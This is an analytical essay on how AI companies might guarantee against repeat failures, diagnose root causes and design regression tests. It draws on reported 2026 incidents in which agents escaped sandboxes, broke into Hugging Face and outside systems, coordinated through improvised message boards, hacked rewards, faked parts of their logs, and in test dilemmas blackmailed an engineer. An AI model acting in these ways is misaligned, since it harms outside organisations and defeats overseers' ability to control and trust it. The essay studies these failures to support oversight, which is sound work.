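OpenAI gave no public guarantee on 6 July, but suppose it had told Hugging Face that day about the trouble with its package service and promised that the trouble would not happen again. Whether OpenAI kept that promise would depend on what counted as the same trouble.

| Width | What would count as a recurrence | After 6 July |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Agents become administrators through the flaw they used in June | The fix held |
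| Route | Agents reach the internet, or each other, through the package service | Failed on 8 July |
| Behaviour | Agents exchange messages or leave their sandbox without permission, by any path | Failed on 8 July |
| Cause | The training and test conditions behind the June activity produce another failure | Failed on 8 July |
| Harm | Agents get into accounts or systems belonging to outsiders | Failed on 9 July, if the events of May count as the first time |

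The success in the first row was real. Agents tried to regain administrator privileges on 9 July and failed, and when they became administrators again on 13 July, they used a different flaw. An engineer who checked the repair on 12 July would have found it working, even though agents were inside Hugging Face's servers at the time.

The row on cause depends on OpenAI's later finding that training had sometimes rewarded the models for getting round obstacles, and that some ExploitGym tasks appeared to be impossible. Nothing the responders did on 5 and 6 July affected either. Deleting the notes did not undo the training, and OpenAI had trained the model mainly responsible for the break-in during the weeks when the first message board existed. Failures with the same cause could also look different. OpenAI found that one agent was told in training to give a social media post a particular time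 but had no button for setting it, so it took control of the machine to change the time. A promise about the cause would have to cover this too, although it involved no message board or outside victim.

The last row is the hardest to fill in. Before July, nobody had reported OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's servers, so on a strict reading Hugging Face was the first victim and July was not a recurrence. But on 26 May, agents on an unrelated task had found six Hugging Face users' logins exposed in public and used them to create a repository on the platform. If the harm is described as "using other people's accounts without permission", July was a recurrence, and a much worse one. So as well as setting a width, the guarantee has to describe the behaviour or harm in words that settle cases like this one.

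### Three hard cases

*A later model fails in the same way.* Companies replace their models every few months, so a guarantee about one named model would soon not cover the models in use. One remedy is to cover the model lineage, meaning a model together with its versions, its training data and the later models derived from it. OpenAI did something like this when it stopped training and running the main model's derivatives on 25 July. Finding all the related models took some time. OpenAI's staff had reported the whole model family shut down by 23 July, but they found one more checkpoint and shut it down on 29 July.

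Counting failures by lineage would still have missed part of what happened on 19 July. That day, agents running on another internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to make themselves administrators. Their model belonged to the same family as OpenAI's planned release Astra but had gone through different final training. It did not need to inherit the idea from the earlier model, because the material was already there. So a later model's failure should count as a recurrence, and the guarantee should cover every model the company runs in the same environment, related or not. This should hold even if the company has retrained the new model and wants to start with a clean record, because if the retraining worked, there will be few failures to count.

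*Another company's model fails.* After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs of its Claude models. It found six in which Claude had got into the systems of real organisations, three in total. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls these events "otherwise quite different" from OpenAI's. OpenAI's models had broken out through an unknown flaw, whereas Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left an internet connection open by mistake and told Claude there was none. A few days later, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies".

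The two statements do not conflict, because Anthropic was comparing routes and Meta was comparing behaviour. Meta's case looks more like Anthropic's than OpenAI's in the route the model took. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes both Meta's and Anthropic's cases to configuration errors, and the AI-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) names Irregular as the testing partner in Meta's case as well.

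Anthropic's account of what caused its incidents changed within a month. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the model's own aims or judgment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, also attributes them to two alignment failures: the models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. This makes the causes of Claude's incidents more similar to those of OpenAI's. A guarantee that defines recurrence by cause needs a rule for reclassifying events when investigators change their minds, as they often will.

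Meta's failures would not breach a promise by OpenAI, because OpenAI cannot prevent them, but OpenAI should still act on the news of them. Anthropic found its own incidents, the earliest from April, only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look. A guarantee could require that whenever any developer reports a failure in the covered class, the company making the guarantee must search its own records by a fixed date and publish the result.

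*The same model does similar harm by a new route.* In one incident that Anthropic disclosed, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, which it treated as part of a simulation, and 15 real systems ran the package. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access for those tests.

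The second case should count as the same failure happening again, because the behaviour was similar and outsiders bore the risk both times. Sealing the first sandbox properly would not have prevented it, since it did not involve the same flaw or route. Anthropic might reasonably say that deliberately giving a model internet access creates a different risk, with different precautions. But the guarantee should cover behaviour, because if it covers only routes, a company can close one after another and keep its promise while the model goes on doing the same thing.

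### One incident, six or eighty

Nobody can count AI failures without a rule for deciding which ones are the same. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) seems to describe the same event as the entry of the same date that names Irregular. One entry mentions unauthorised changes to a system, while the other states that no damage occurred.

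The figures for OpenAI differ much more. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six further reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, which Fried and Sabin (2026) called safety incidents in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Two months later California sued the company. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI and others have identified "similar attacks" since the one on Hugging Face.

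All these numbers could be right, like the competing tallies of Canada's Calls to Action. "Lost control of an agent" may include an agent that briefly left its sandbox and affected nothing. California and OpenAI each chose how broadly to describe the failure after the event. California has an interest in a broad class, because 80 events look like a pattern rather than an accident. Companies can benefit from a broad class too. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered the lawsuit by calling misalignment a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". That description attributes the failure to the whole industry, which makes OpenAI's share of the blame look smaller.

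### The scope dilemma

A company that sits down to write its guarantee has a harder problem than vague wording. It can be set out as an argument:

1. A guarantee is better than a bare assurance only if outsiders can find out whether the company is keeping it.
2. They can find out only if the guarantee describes the failure so exactly that they know where to look and would agree on what they found.
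3. Only a description built from the details of a past failure, such as a named flaw or service, is that exact.
4. The next failure will probably differ from the last one in those details.
5. So a guarantee that outsiders can check will probably not cover the next failure.
6. A guarantee that covers behaviour, causes or harm in general would apply to the next failure, but outsiders could not check it.

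The company seems to have a choice between a promise that protects hardly anyone and a promise that nobody can verify.

The fourth step is more plausible for AI agents than for most technology. A worn brake fails in much the same way each time, and replacing it solves the problem. When one approach is blocked, an agent with a hard task and plenty of time tries others, so each repair changes where the next failure will occur. The events of 8 July fit this pattern well.

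Exact repeats do happen, however. In four of Anthropic's six runs, Claude attacked the same company for the same reason. The testers had invented a target whose name matched a real website, and the internet connection was open. Keeping a narrow promise to check names and connections before each test would have prevented all four. Narrow promises are therefore more useful than the dilemma suggests. They stop the repeats that are easiest to stop, and outsiders learn something important about a company if it cannot keep even a narrow promise.

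A broad promise can be partly checked. "No agent of ours will break into anybody else's systems" is impossible to confirm but easy to refute, since one break-in is enough. However, a lack of reported break-ins is weak evidence that the promise is being kept. None of the organisations that Claude got into had noticed. Had Anthropic made such a promise in March, it would have appeared to be keeping it until late July, and for longer if nobody had searched the records. A broad promise can even discourage a company from looking for break-ins.

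Behaviour lies between these extremes. Investigators can agree on what counts as an agent leaving its sandbox, run the agent many times and count how often it leaves, even though they cannot list in advance every way it might do so. This is the clearest exception to the third step, and it suggests that a company should make different promises depending on how broadly the failure is defined.

### A guarantee in tiers

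Such a guarantee could have three tiers. The company would promise that the named flaw will not return, that the behaviour will stay below a stated rate, and that it will follow a fixed procedure for failures nobody foresaw.

The tier that covers the flaw can be absolute, and one recurrence breaks it. After 6 July, OpenAI could have promised that the route to administrator access it had just blocked would stay blocked, and that agents would never again share a login for the package service. These promises would not be trivial to keep. OpenAI notes that production environments change rapidly, and that seemingly unrelated changes can combine to open a security gap by accident. A closed gap in a research network could reopen in the same way.

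Most of the protection would come from the rate, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a company promises that its agents will get into outsiders' systems in no more than one evaluation run in 10,000. Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A company with that record would have kept its promise even though its models broke into three organisations. If it ran ten times as many tests the following year and the rate stayed the same, it would have about 60 such runs and still be within its limit. The guarantee therefore needs to limit the number of serious events as well as the rate.

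A rate per run also treats runs as separate, but the agents in July were in contact with each other. More than 50 had joined the main board within a few hours of its first message. If one agent finds a way out and tells the others, a very rare event can quickly become common, so a low rate among isolated agents is weak evidence that the failure will stay rare when agents can find each other.

A guarantee should separate serious failures from minor ones, because an overall rate can hide a rise in the serious cases. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly level, while serious cases, such as passing on data, had risen sharply. A limit on all such messages would have missed that rise. The rate also depends on how the model is run. OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises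 infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. The agents in July were running without them, so the lower rate did not apply to them. A stated rate should apply to the conditions in which the company runs its models, including the riskiest ones.

The procedure covers failures that the other promises miss. OpenAI warns that "Future incidents may not resemble this one". A company cannot promise to prevent a failure it has not imagined, but it can promise how its staff will respond when they see something they do not understand: who can stop a run, how long they may take to decide, whom they must tell and when they will publish. Outsiders can check whether the company keeps these promises whenever an alert goes off. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule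 for its most severe alerts. Responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

One objection is that a procedure starts only after a failure has begun. In July, agents went from controlling part of one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours, and OpenAI's alert came a week later. A rule about responding to alerts doesn't help until there is an alert. The tiers therefore don't cover a rare, severe failure that happens in a new way and that nobody notices in time. The company should say so openly, so that people can take their own precautions.

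A company might also be tempted to classify an awkward event under whichever tier requires the least of the company. It could call the message board of 8 July unforeseen, because the agents had found a new way to store their notes, and claim that it only had to follow its procedure. The guarantee can prevent this by requiring that an event count in every tier it fits, and that somebody outside the company decide which tiers those are.

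If OpenAI had made such a promise at the start of May, the procedure would have mattered well before the other tiers, because there was no named flaw yet and probably no agreed rate. Staff saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, and saw the messages again on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists both among the signals that the company failed to act on. A rule that staff must pause a run when agents communicate without permission, even if nobody yet understands why, would have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before any agent ran a command on a Hugging Face server.

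## Finding the cause and showing that the fix removes it

A rule for pausing a run limits the damage, but the model is the same when the run restarts. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July after repairing the package service, and within about a day an agent had reached the internet again. A company has to know why its agents were looking for flaws before it can promise more than the repair of one flaw.

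### Four things people call the cause

A root cause is a condition without which the failure would not have happened and whose removal would prevent similar failures. Both parts of this definition are counterfactual, meaning they concern what would happen if one thing were different.

Suppose three things were true when the agent read another customer's private files. Its own customer had given it six hours to summarise a contract that did not exist. Somebody had left the wrong permissions on a shared folder. Training had rewarded the model for every task it finished, no matter how it did so. An investigator could call any of these the cause.

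The request was the trigger, the event that set off the failure. A different request would have prevented the failure that day, but another impossible request would soon have arrived. The six hours were a contributing condition. They made the failure more likely but were not necessary for it, since the agent might have opened the folder after ten minutes. The permissions were a missed defence, a safeguard that would have stopped the agent if it had worked. The training is the best candidate for the root cause. A model that had not learned to finish by any means would probably have reported that the contract was missing and left other people's folders alone.

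Missed defences cause the most confusion because they pass the first half of the test. With the right permissions, the agent could not have read those files. But correcting the permissions on one folder doesn't stop the agent from trying others. If the company's guarantee covers only that folder, the permissions are the root cause and the repair is complete. If it covers agents going through files that nobody gave them, the company has to keep looking for the cause. The company therefore has to decide which class of failure it is promising to prevent before it can identify the root cause.

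The test can also mislead when two conditions would each have been enough. If the agent had also held an administrator's password, it could have read the files with or without the wrong permissions. An investigator who removed one condition at a time would see no difference and conclude that neither was a cause. Investigators need to remove suspected causes together as well as separately.

### A model has no faulty line

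In ordinary software, an engineer can often find the line of code that caused a failure, change it and confirm that the failure is gone. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and none of them contains an instruction to look in other people's folders. Engineers can change the situation the model faces, the instructions and software around it, or the training that produced it, and then see whether it behaves differently. With a saved checkpoint, testing the first two kinds of change may take hours. Changing the training can mean repeating weeks of computation, and the new model will differ from the old one in more ways than the engineers intended.

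Behaviour also varies from run to run, because a model chooses its words partly at random. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's tests. If someone had changed something and then seen no such actions in a single run, that would have been almost no evidence that the change worked, since most runs had none anyway.

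Investigators have to compare failure rates. If a model fails in 20% of runs when a condition is present and in 5% when it is absent, removing the condition would prevent about three quarters of the failures, but nobody could tell whether a particular failure was among them.

Evidence about causes comes in three grades. In a correlation, the failure and the suspected cause occur together. A reconstruction uses logs to trace the steps from the suspected cause to the failure in actual cases. In an experiment, investigators change the suspected cause, keep everything else as steady as possible and measure the result.

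### OpenAI's account of July 2026

OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that worked on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. It also described training that had rewarded similar behaviour and safeguards that were switched off. In a companion post, OpenAI called this its "evolving understanding of the contributing factors", which is fair because the evidence for the factors varies a lot.

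ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model in OpenAI's internal evaluations had ever solved. But 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. On these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

METR backed this correlation with a reconstruction, in which the agents that began looking for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task, and the agent that started the main board was asking for help with one. Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, though. An impossible task was also not enough by itself to make an agent join the main board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 joined. If the tasks were spread evenly among them, thousands of agents had an unsolved task and never joined.

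Reward hacking means earning reward in training or evaluation in a way the task's designers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, by comparing its own outputs with the original's. Instead, the agent found a way to write files into the environment that held the original, copied the program and submitted the copy, and the training system rewarded it. OpenAI's reviewers also searched the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work, and found that both cheating and probing beyond the limits of the task became more common during training.

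The individual cases are solidly reconstructed and leave little doubt that training sometimes rewarded the wrong thing. The rates rose, as one would expect if the model was learning from those rewards. However, a model also becomes more capable during training, and a more capable model may find more ways out of its sandbox even if it was never rewarded for using one. The evidence that the rewards caused the behaviour in July is therefore still correlational.

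OpenAI has a similar explanation for the messages. It trains its models to divide up work using an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit spread to improvised channels. This is plausible but still a hypothesis.

The evidence that working time was a cause is somewhat stronger. OpenAI ran the agents at several levels of reasoning effort, some far above what its customers can buy, and agents run at higher levels were more likely to join the board. Because OpenAI set the levels itself, this comes close to an experiment, provided that agents at every level had the same mix of tasks. But a longer run gives an agent more chances to do anything, so working time looks more like a contributing condition than a root cause.

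Only the missing safeguards have been tested in a real experiment. The tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the model with its production software and system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before any task. OpenAI also ran auto-review, a second model that checks risky actions before they take effect, on records of the July runs, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But the agents in the records could not react to being blocked, and live agents might have tried another route, as the agents in July did repeatedly.

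| Suspected cause | Evidence so far | An experiment that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Correlation and reconstruction | Run the same checkpoint in a sealed copy of the environment, with the 198 tasks replaced by hard ones that have a known solution |
| Training that rewarded probing | Reconstruction of single cases; correlation for their effect | Retrain from an early checkpoint without rewarding solutions that break the task's limits, then compare the two models |
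| Training with the collaboration tool | Hypothesis | Retrain without the tool and count improvised messages |
| Long working time | Correlation, close to an experiment | Assign effort levels at random to agents with the same task |
| Missing production safeguards | Experiment and replayed records | Add the system prompt, software and auto-review one at a time, in live runs |

OpenAI has tested a missed defence much better than it has tested the most likely root cause, partly because adding a system prompt takes minutes and retraining a large model takes weeks. OpenAI could start with a smaller model. If that model stopped probing once the rewards changed, this would be useful evidence. If it never probed before the change, it might lack the skill.

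The combination of conditions that OpenAI calls "rare" may also not be rare. If impossible tasks, very long work and messages between agents each occurred independently in one run out of ten, all three would coincide in one run out of a thousand. But an agent with an impossible task works longer because it cannot finish, and looks for help because it is stuck. If impossible tasks bring about the other two conditions, the combination is nearly as common as impossible tasks are. Impossible tasks are better described as a trigger that OpenAI should expect its models to meet again, because it admits that at the scale of its training it is difficult to make sure every problem can be solved as intended.

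The investigators also disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were trying to find the solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag (the piece of data that proves a successful hack) for any task. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting the flag in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have handed in the flag and passed.

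The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the agents wanted solutions, OpenAI could remove the motive by keeping solutions off the internet. But if METR is right, that would have changed very little, because the agents already had the flags. OpenAI could test the two explanations by telling one group of agents exactly how the scorer works and leaving another to guess.

### The records an investigation needs

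All of these experiments require detailed records. To rerun a failure, investigators need the exact checkpoint and settings, the system prompt, the agent's tools and permissions, and everything those tools returned. To examine the training, they also need the training tasks and a record of what earned reward. Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on published information, which usually leaves out the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning and its browsing history.

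Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish agent traces, which show what engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Traces would help outsiders check most of the July account. They wouldn't help much with the most important link, because a trace of the break-in doesn't show which behaviour earned reward two months earlier. METR did not examine that link, since the training incidents were outside its scope. It also did not try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

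The records may also be wrong. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, and because these were so long, they left much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. The transcripts were missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. In roughly 7% of those evaluated, agents had faked small parts of the record, making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI, however, reported that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both reports could be true if there was more than one set of logs. Either way, a company that wants outsiders to believe its diagnosis should keep a copy of the logs that no agent can alter.

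Even an accurate transcript may explain less in future. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing need at Anthropic for forensic investigation and root-cause analysis, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore also studies the calculations inside the model, which can hold clues missing from its written reasoning.

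### The chatbot that flattered its users

A less dramatic failure shows that a company can quickly find a plausible cause without proving it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff clearly saw the problem. They changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

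OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, it gave a more complicated account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT-4o update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

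Going back to the old version gave users more balanced replies again, so something in the update had caused the problem, but OpenAI could not tell from this which change was responsible. Three changes can be combined in eight ways, including none and all of them. If OpenAI had trained all eight versions and tested each for sycophancy, it could have seen whether one change was enough to cause the problem or whether it took two. Each further change doubles the number of versions. OpenAI had tested individual changes before combining them, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy, so those results could not identify the cause.

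How OpenAI missed the problem is better documented than what caused it. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because a trial with a small number of users went well. The trial measured whether people liked the model, and people often like a model that flatters them.

OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the numbers looked good, to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These are sensible changes to how OpenAI reviews and announces models, but none commits it to changing how it combines reward signals, which it had named as the cause.

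In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's main model, and reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in conversations designed to provoke them. OpenAI had lacked such a test in April. The result was encouraging, but it could not confirm the diagnosis, because the two models differed in far more than their use of thumbs-up ratings. Those ratings were also not the only source of pressure to please users. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, so many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days.

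### Do fixes carry over to new situations?

Anthropic has published the most detailed public attempt to find the cause of an alignment failure and test the remedy. The failure appeared in 2025, when its researchers put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent discovered that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude, sometimes blackmailed him.

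Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for Claude's blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged it. The rest of Claude's training, such as training in coding, might have taught the model to behave badly. Or, because nearly all the training in good behaviour used ordinary chats, a model acting as an agent might have relied on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous machines.

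The researchers settled on the gap as the main explanation. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma had another name, as if its good training were tied to the character called Claude. It behaved better after they trained it on new stories about decent AIs, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Further training did not undo the improvement, which the researchers took as evidence against the other explanations.

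The conclusion is reasonable, but two of these steps are weaker than they look. First, a remedy can work without revealing the cause. Aspirin, for example, relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Showing that old science fiction was the cause would require training a model without it. Second, the further training used tasks meant to teach harmless behaviour, so it was a poor test of whether training in coding or other skills had taught Claude something bad.

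The results on remedies are more convincing. The researchers first tried the obvious fix, training Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the test. The average rate of misbehaviour across three dilemmas fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much of this training it fell to about 1%.

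The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The AI itself was never tempted and had no tools to misuse. This produced the same improvement as the best training on temptations, with one twenty-eighth of the text. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

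A company that checked only the three dilemmas might have accepted either approach. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. In that audit, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on temptations like those in the test, almost never used blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

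Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this awareness inside the model, the rate rose to about 8%. A narrow fix can therefore do some harm, because tests may stop detecting the problem while much of it remains.

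Other work suggests that a fix that works on one model may not work on another. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different values, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models learned different values from that shared training. A company that repairs one model therefore cannot assume that the repair will work on a successor whose earlier training was different.

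Narrow fixes are also becoming very easy to produce. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked by itself on ten kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy, one at a time. For all ten it found training that improved the target benchmarks without making the models less capable. Using several benchmarks for each failure makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one. But Kutasov and colleagues also improved the score on their target benchmark with training that did not improve results on the wider audit. Seven months after their mostly hopeful results, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

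For the July 2026 failure, OpenAI plans targeted remedies for each kind of misbehaviour it saw, along with broader safety training. The broader training looks more promising, but Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in training that encourages it. OpenAI suspects this is what happened, so ethics training would not be enough if the rewards stayed the same.

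### Where to stop asking why

Every cause has causes of its own. Agents broke into Hugging Face to pass tests they could not pass honestly. They kept trying because training had sometimes rewarded getting round obstacles. Training had rewarded this because some tasks were broken and the graders accepted the results. The tasks were broken because OpenAI was running more of them than its staff could check, which resulted from decisions about money and deadlines. Sceptics can fairly object that a "root cause" is only the point where the investigators stopped. A company also has an interest in stopping at a cause that is cheap to fix or embarrasses nobody.

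What an investigation finds also depends on how widely it searches. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a batch from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the batch in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that it contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, which turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious. The fourth involved the same faulty internet connection as the rest, so the explanation still held, but Anthropic's earlier account had missed one of the four incidents and dated the start of the problem three months too late.

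A failure has no final cause, but a company doesn't need one. It can stop investigating when it has found a condition whose removal prevents new variants of the failure that it didn't use to design the fix. Outsiders can check whether it has met this standard. A shallow cause is therefore sometimes enough. If the guarantee covers only tests that accidentally connect to the internet, checking each test's connection prevents the variants, and the company doesn't need to explain Claude's motives.

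The choice of variants matters a lot, so somebody who did not design the fix should write them and include some that look nothing like the original incident. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to teaching a neural network to recognise forks. Most tests are like showing it another ordinary fork from a familiar angle, but a wooden fork with two tines would be much harder. After the July incident, an easy variant would be another package service with another flaw. A harder one would be a spreadsheet task with a missing file, to see whether the agent reports the problem or starts probing the computer network.

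A fix can also pass such a test without removing the cause. OpenAI's production safeguards might prevent many variants even if the underlying model keeps the same tendencies. That is good enough wherever the safeguards are running, but in July they were not running. A company that relies on safeguards has to promise that they will be in place, or that something equally strong will replace them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) treated its own incident as two problems, one with the test environment and one with the model's behavior. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI improved its sandboxes and monitoring, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. It also investigated why the model had acted that way, and Anthropic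 did its own analysis. This division makes sense because the tester can fix the environment, but only the developer can change the model's training. It also makes it harder for either one to end its investigation after finding the other's mistake.

OpenAI's staff let the work continue after the warnings of May and June, and this condition of the July case also passes the counterfactual test. Routinely stopping work after such warnings would also catch many failures with quite different technical causes. OpenAI limited its report to technical lessons and said it was reviewing its response to such warnings separately. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. The published inquiries therefore explain why the agents kept going much more fully than why staff let them.

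## What a clean regression test can and cannot show

After a company fixes the cause of a failure, it still has to check whether the fix survives the next change to its systems. Engineers do this with a regression test, which they build from a past failure and rerun on each new version to see whether the failure has returned.

OpenAI had something like a clean result on 6 July 2026, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through its rebuilt package service failed. About 35 hours later, an agent got through. Three failed attempts were too few, but it is harder to say how many would have been enough.

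### Turning an incident into a test

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI built a test from its own July 2026 incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

The researchers began by reproducing the failure. During a long task, the software around a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, so the model has room to continue. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and restarted the model from there. A simulator with no internet access supplied replies in place of real websites.

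Next the researchers confirmed that the old model, Mythos 5, still failed. If the faulty model passes a test, the test cannot detect the same fault in a successor. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even after the researchers had made 16 edits to the summary indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

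A replay covers only one situation, so the researchers used an automated pipeline to write 100 varied scenarios. In each, a model working on a simulated security exercise has already failed several times and could try to attack a third party outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the third party in 60% of runs. The researchers also recorded how far each run got, from looking into the third party to delivering the code, so they could see attacks the model began but abandoned.

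To use such a test in a guarantee, a company would have to take three steps that AISI's investigation did not require. It would hide some scenarios from the engineers working on the fix, preferably by having someone outside the company keep them. It would set the number of runs and the maximum acceptable number of failures before seeing any results. It would then rerun the test on every new version, including versions it never meant to release. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype, so OpenAI would have missed it by running the test only before public releases. OpenAI now plans alignment evaluations for internal models too, including those it uses to teach other models.

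The sandbox needs regression tests as well. A small program inside it could try the old login, the blocked addresses and the old administrator route every night, and raise an alarm if any worked. OpenAI is adding automated probes of its controls and developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments. A test of a known route can be fairly conclusive, because the same request to an unchanged service usually gets the same response. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so testing it requires statistical methods.

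### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a model fails in a proportion *p* of runs and the runs are independent. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Mythos 5 failed in 9 of AISI's 43 original runs, a rate of about 21%. If nothing had changed, five further runs would still all have been clean about 31% of the time (0.79^5 ≈ 0.31). It takes 13 clean runs to bring that probability below 5%.

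The same reasoning gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* clean runs. Set the chance of a lucky streak at 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean runs, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a million uses a day |
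|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A company therefore needs about 30,000 clean runs to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that people use a million times a day could still fail 100 times a day. Three attempts are too few for the approximation, but the exact formula puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 63% after OpenAI's three failed attempts.

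The 95% confidence level means that a model with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test less than one time in twenty. The company cannot conclude from a pass that its model is 95% likely to be below the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely the fix was to work in the first place.

Faults as rare as 1 in 10,000 matter in practice. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported some misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 runs, a test of 3,000 runs will miss it about three times in four.

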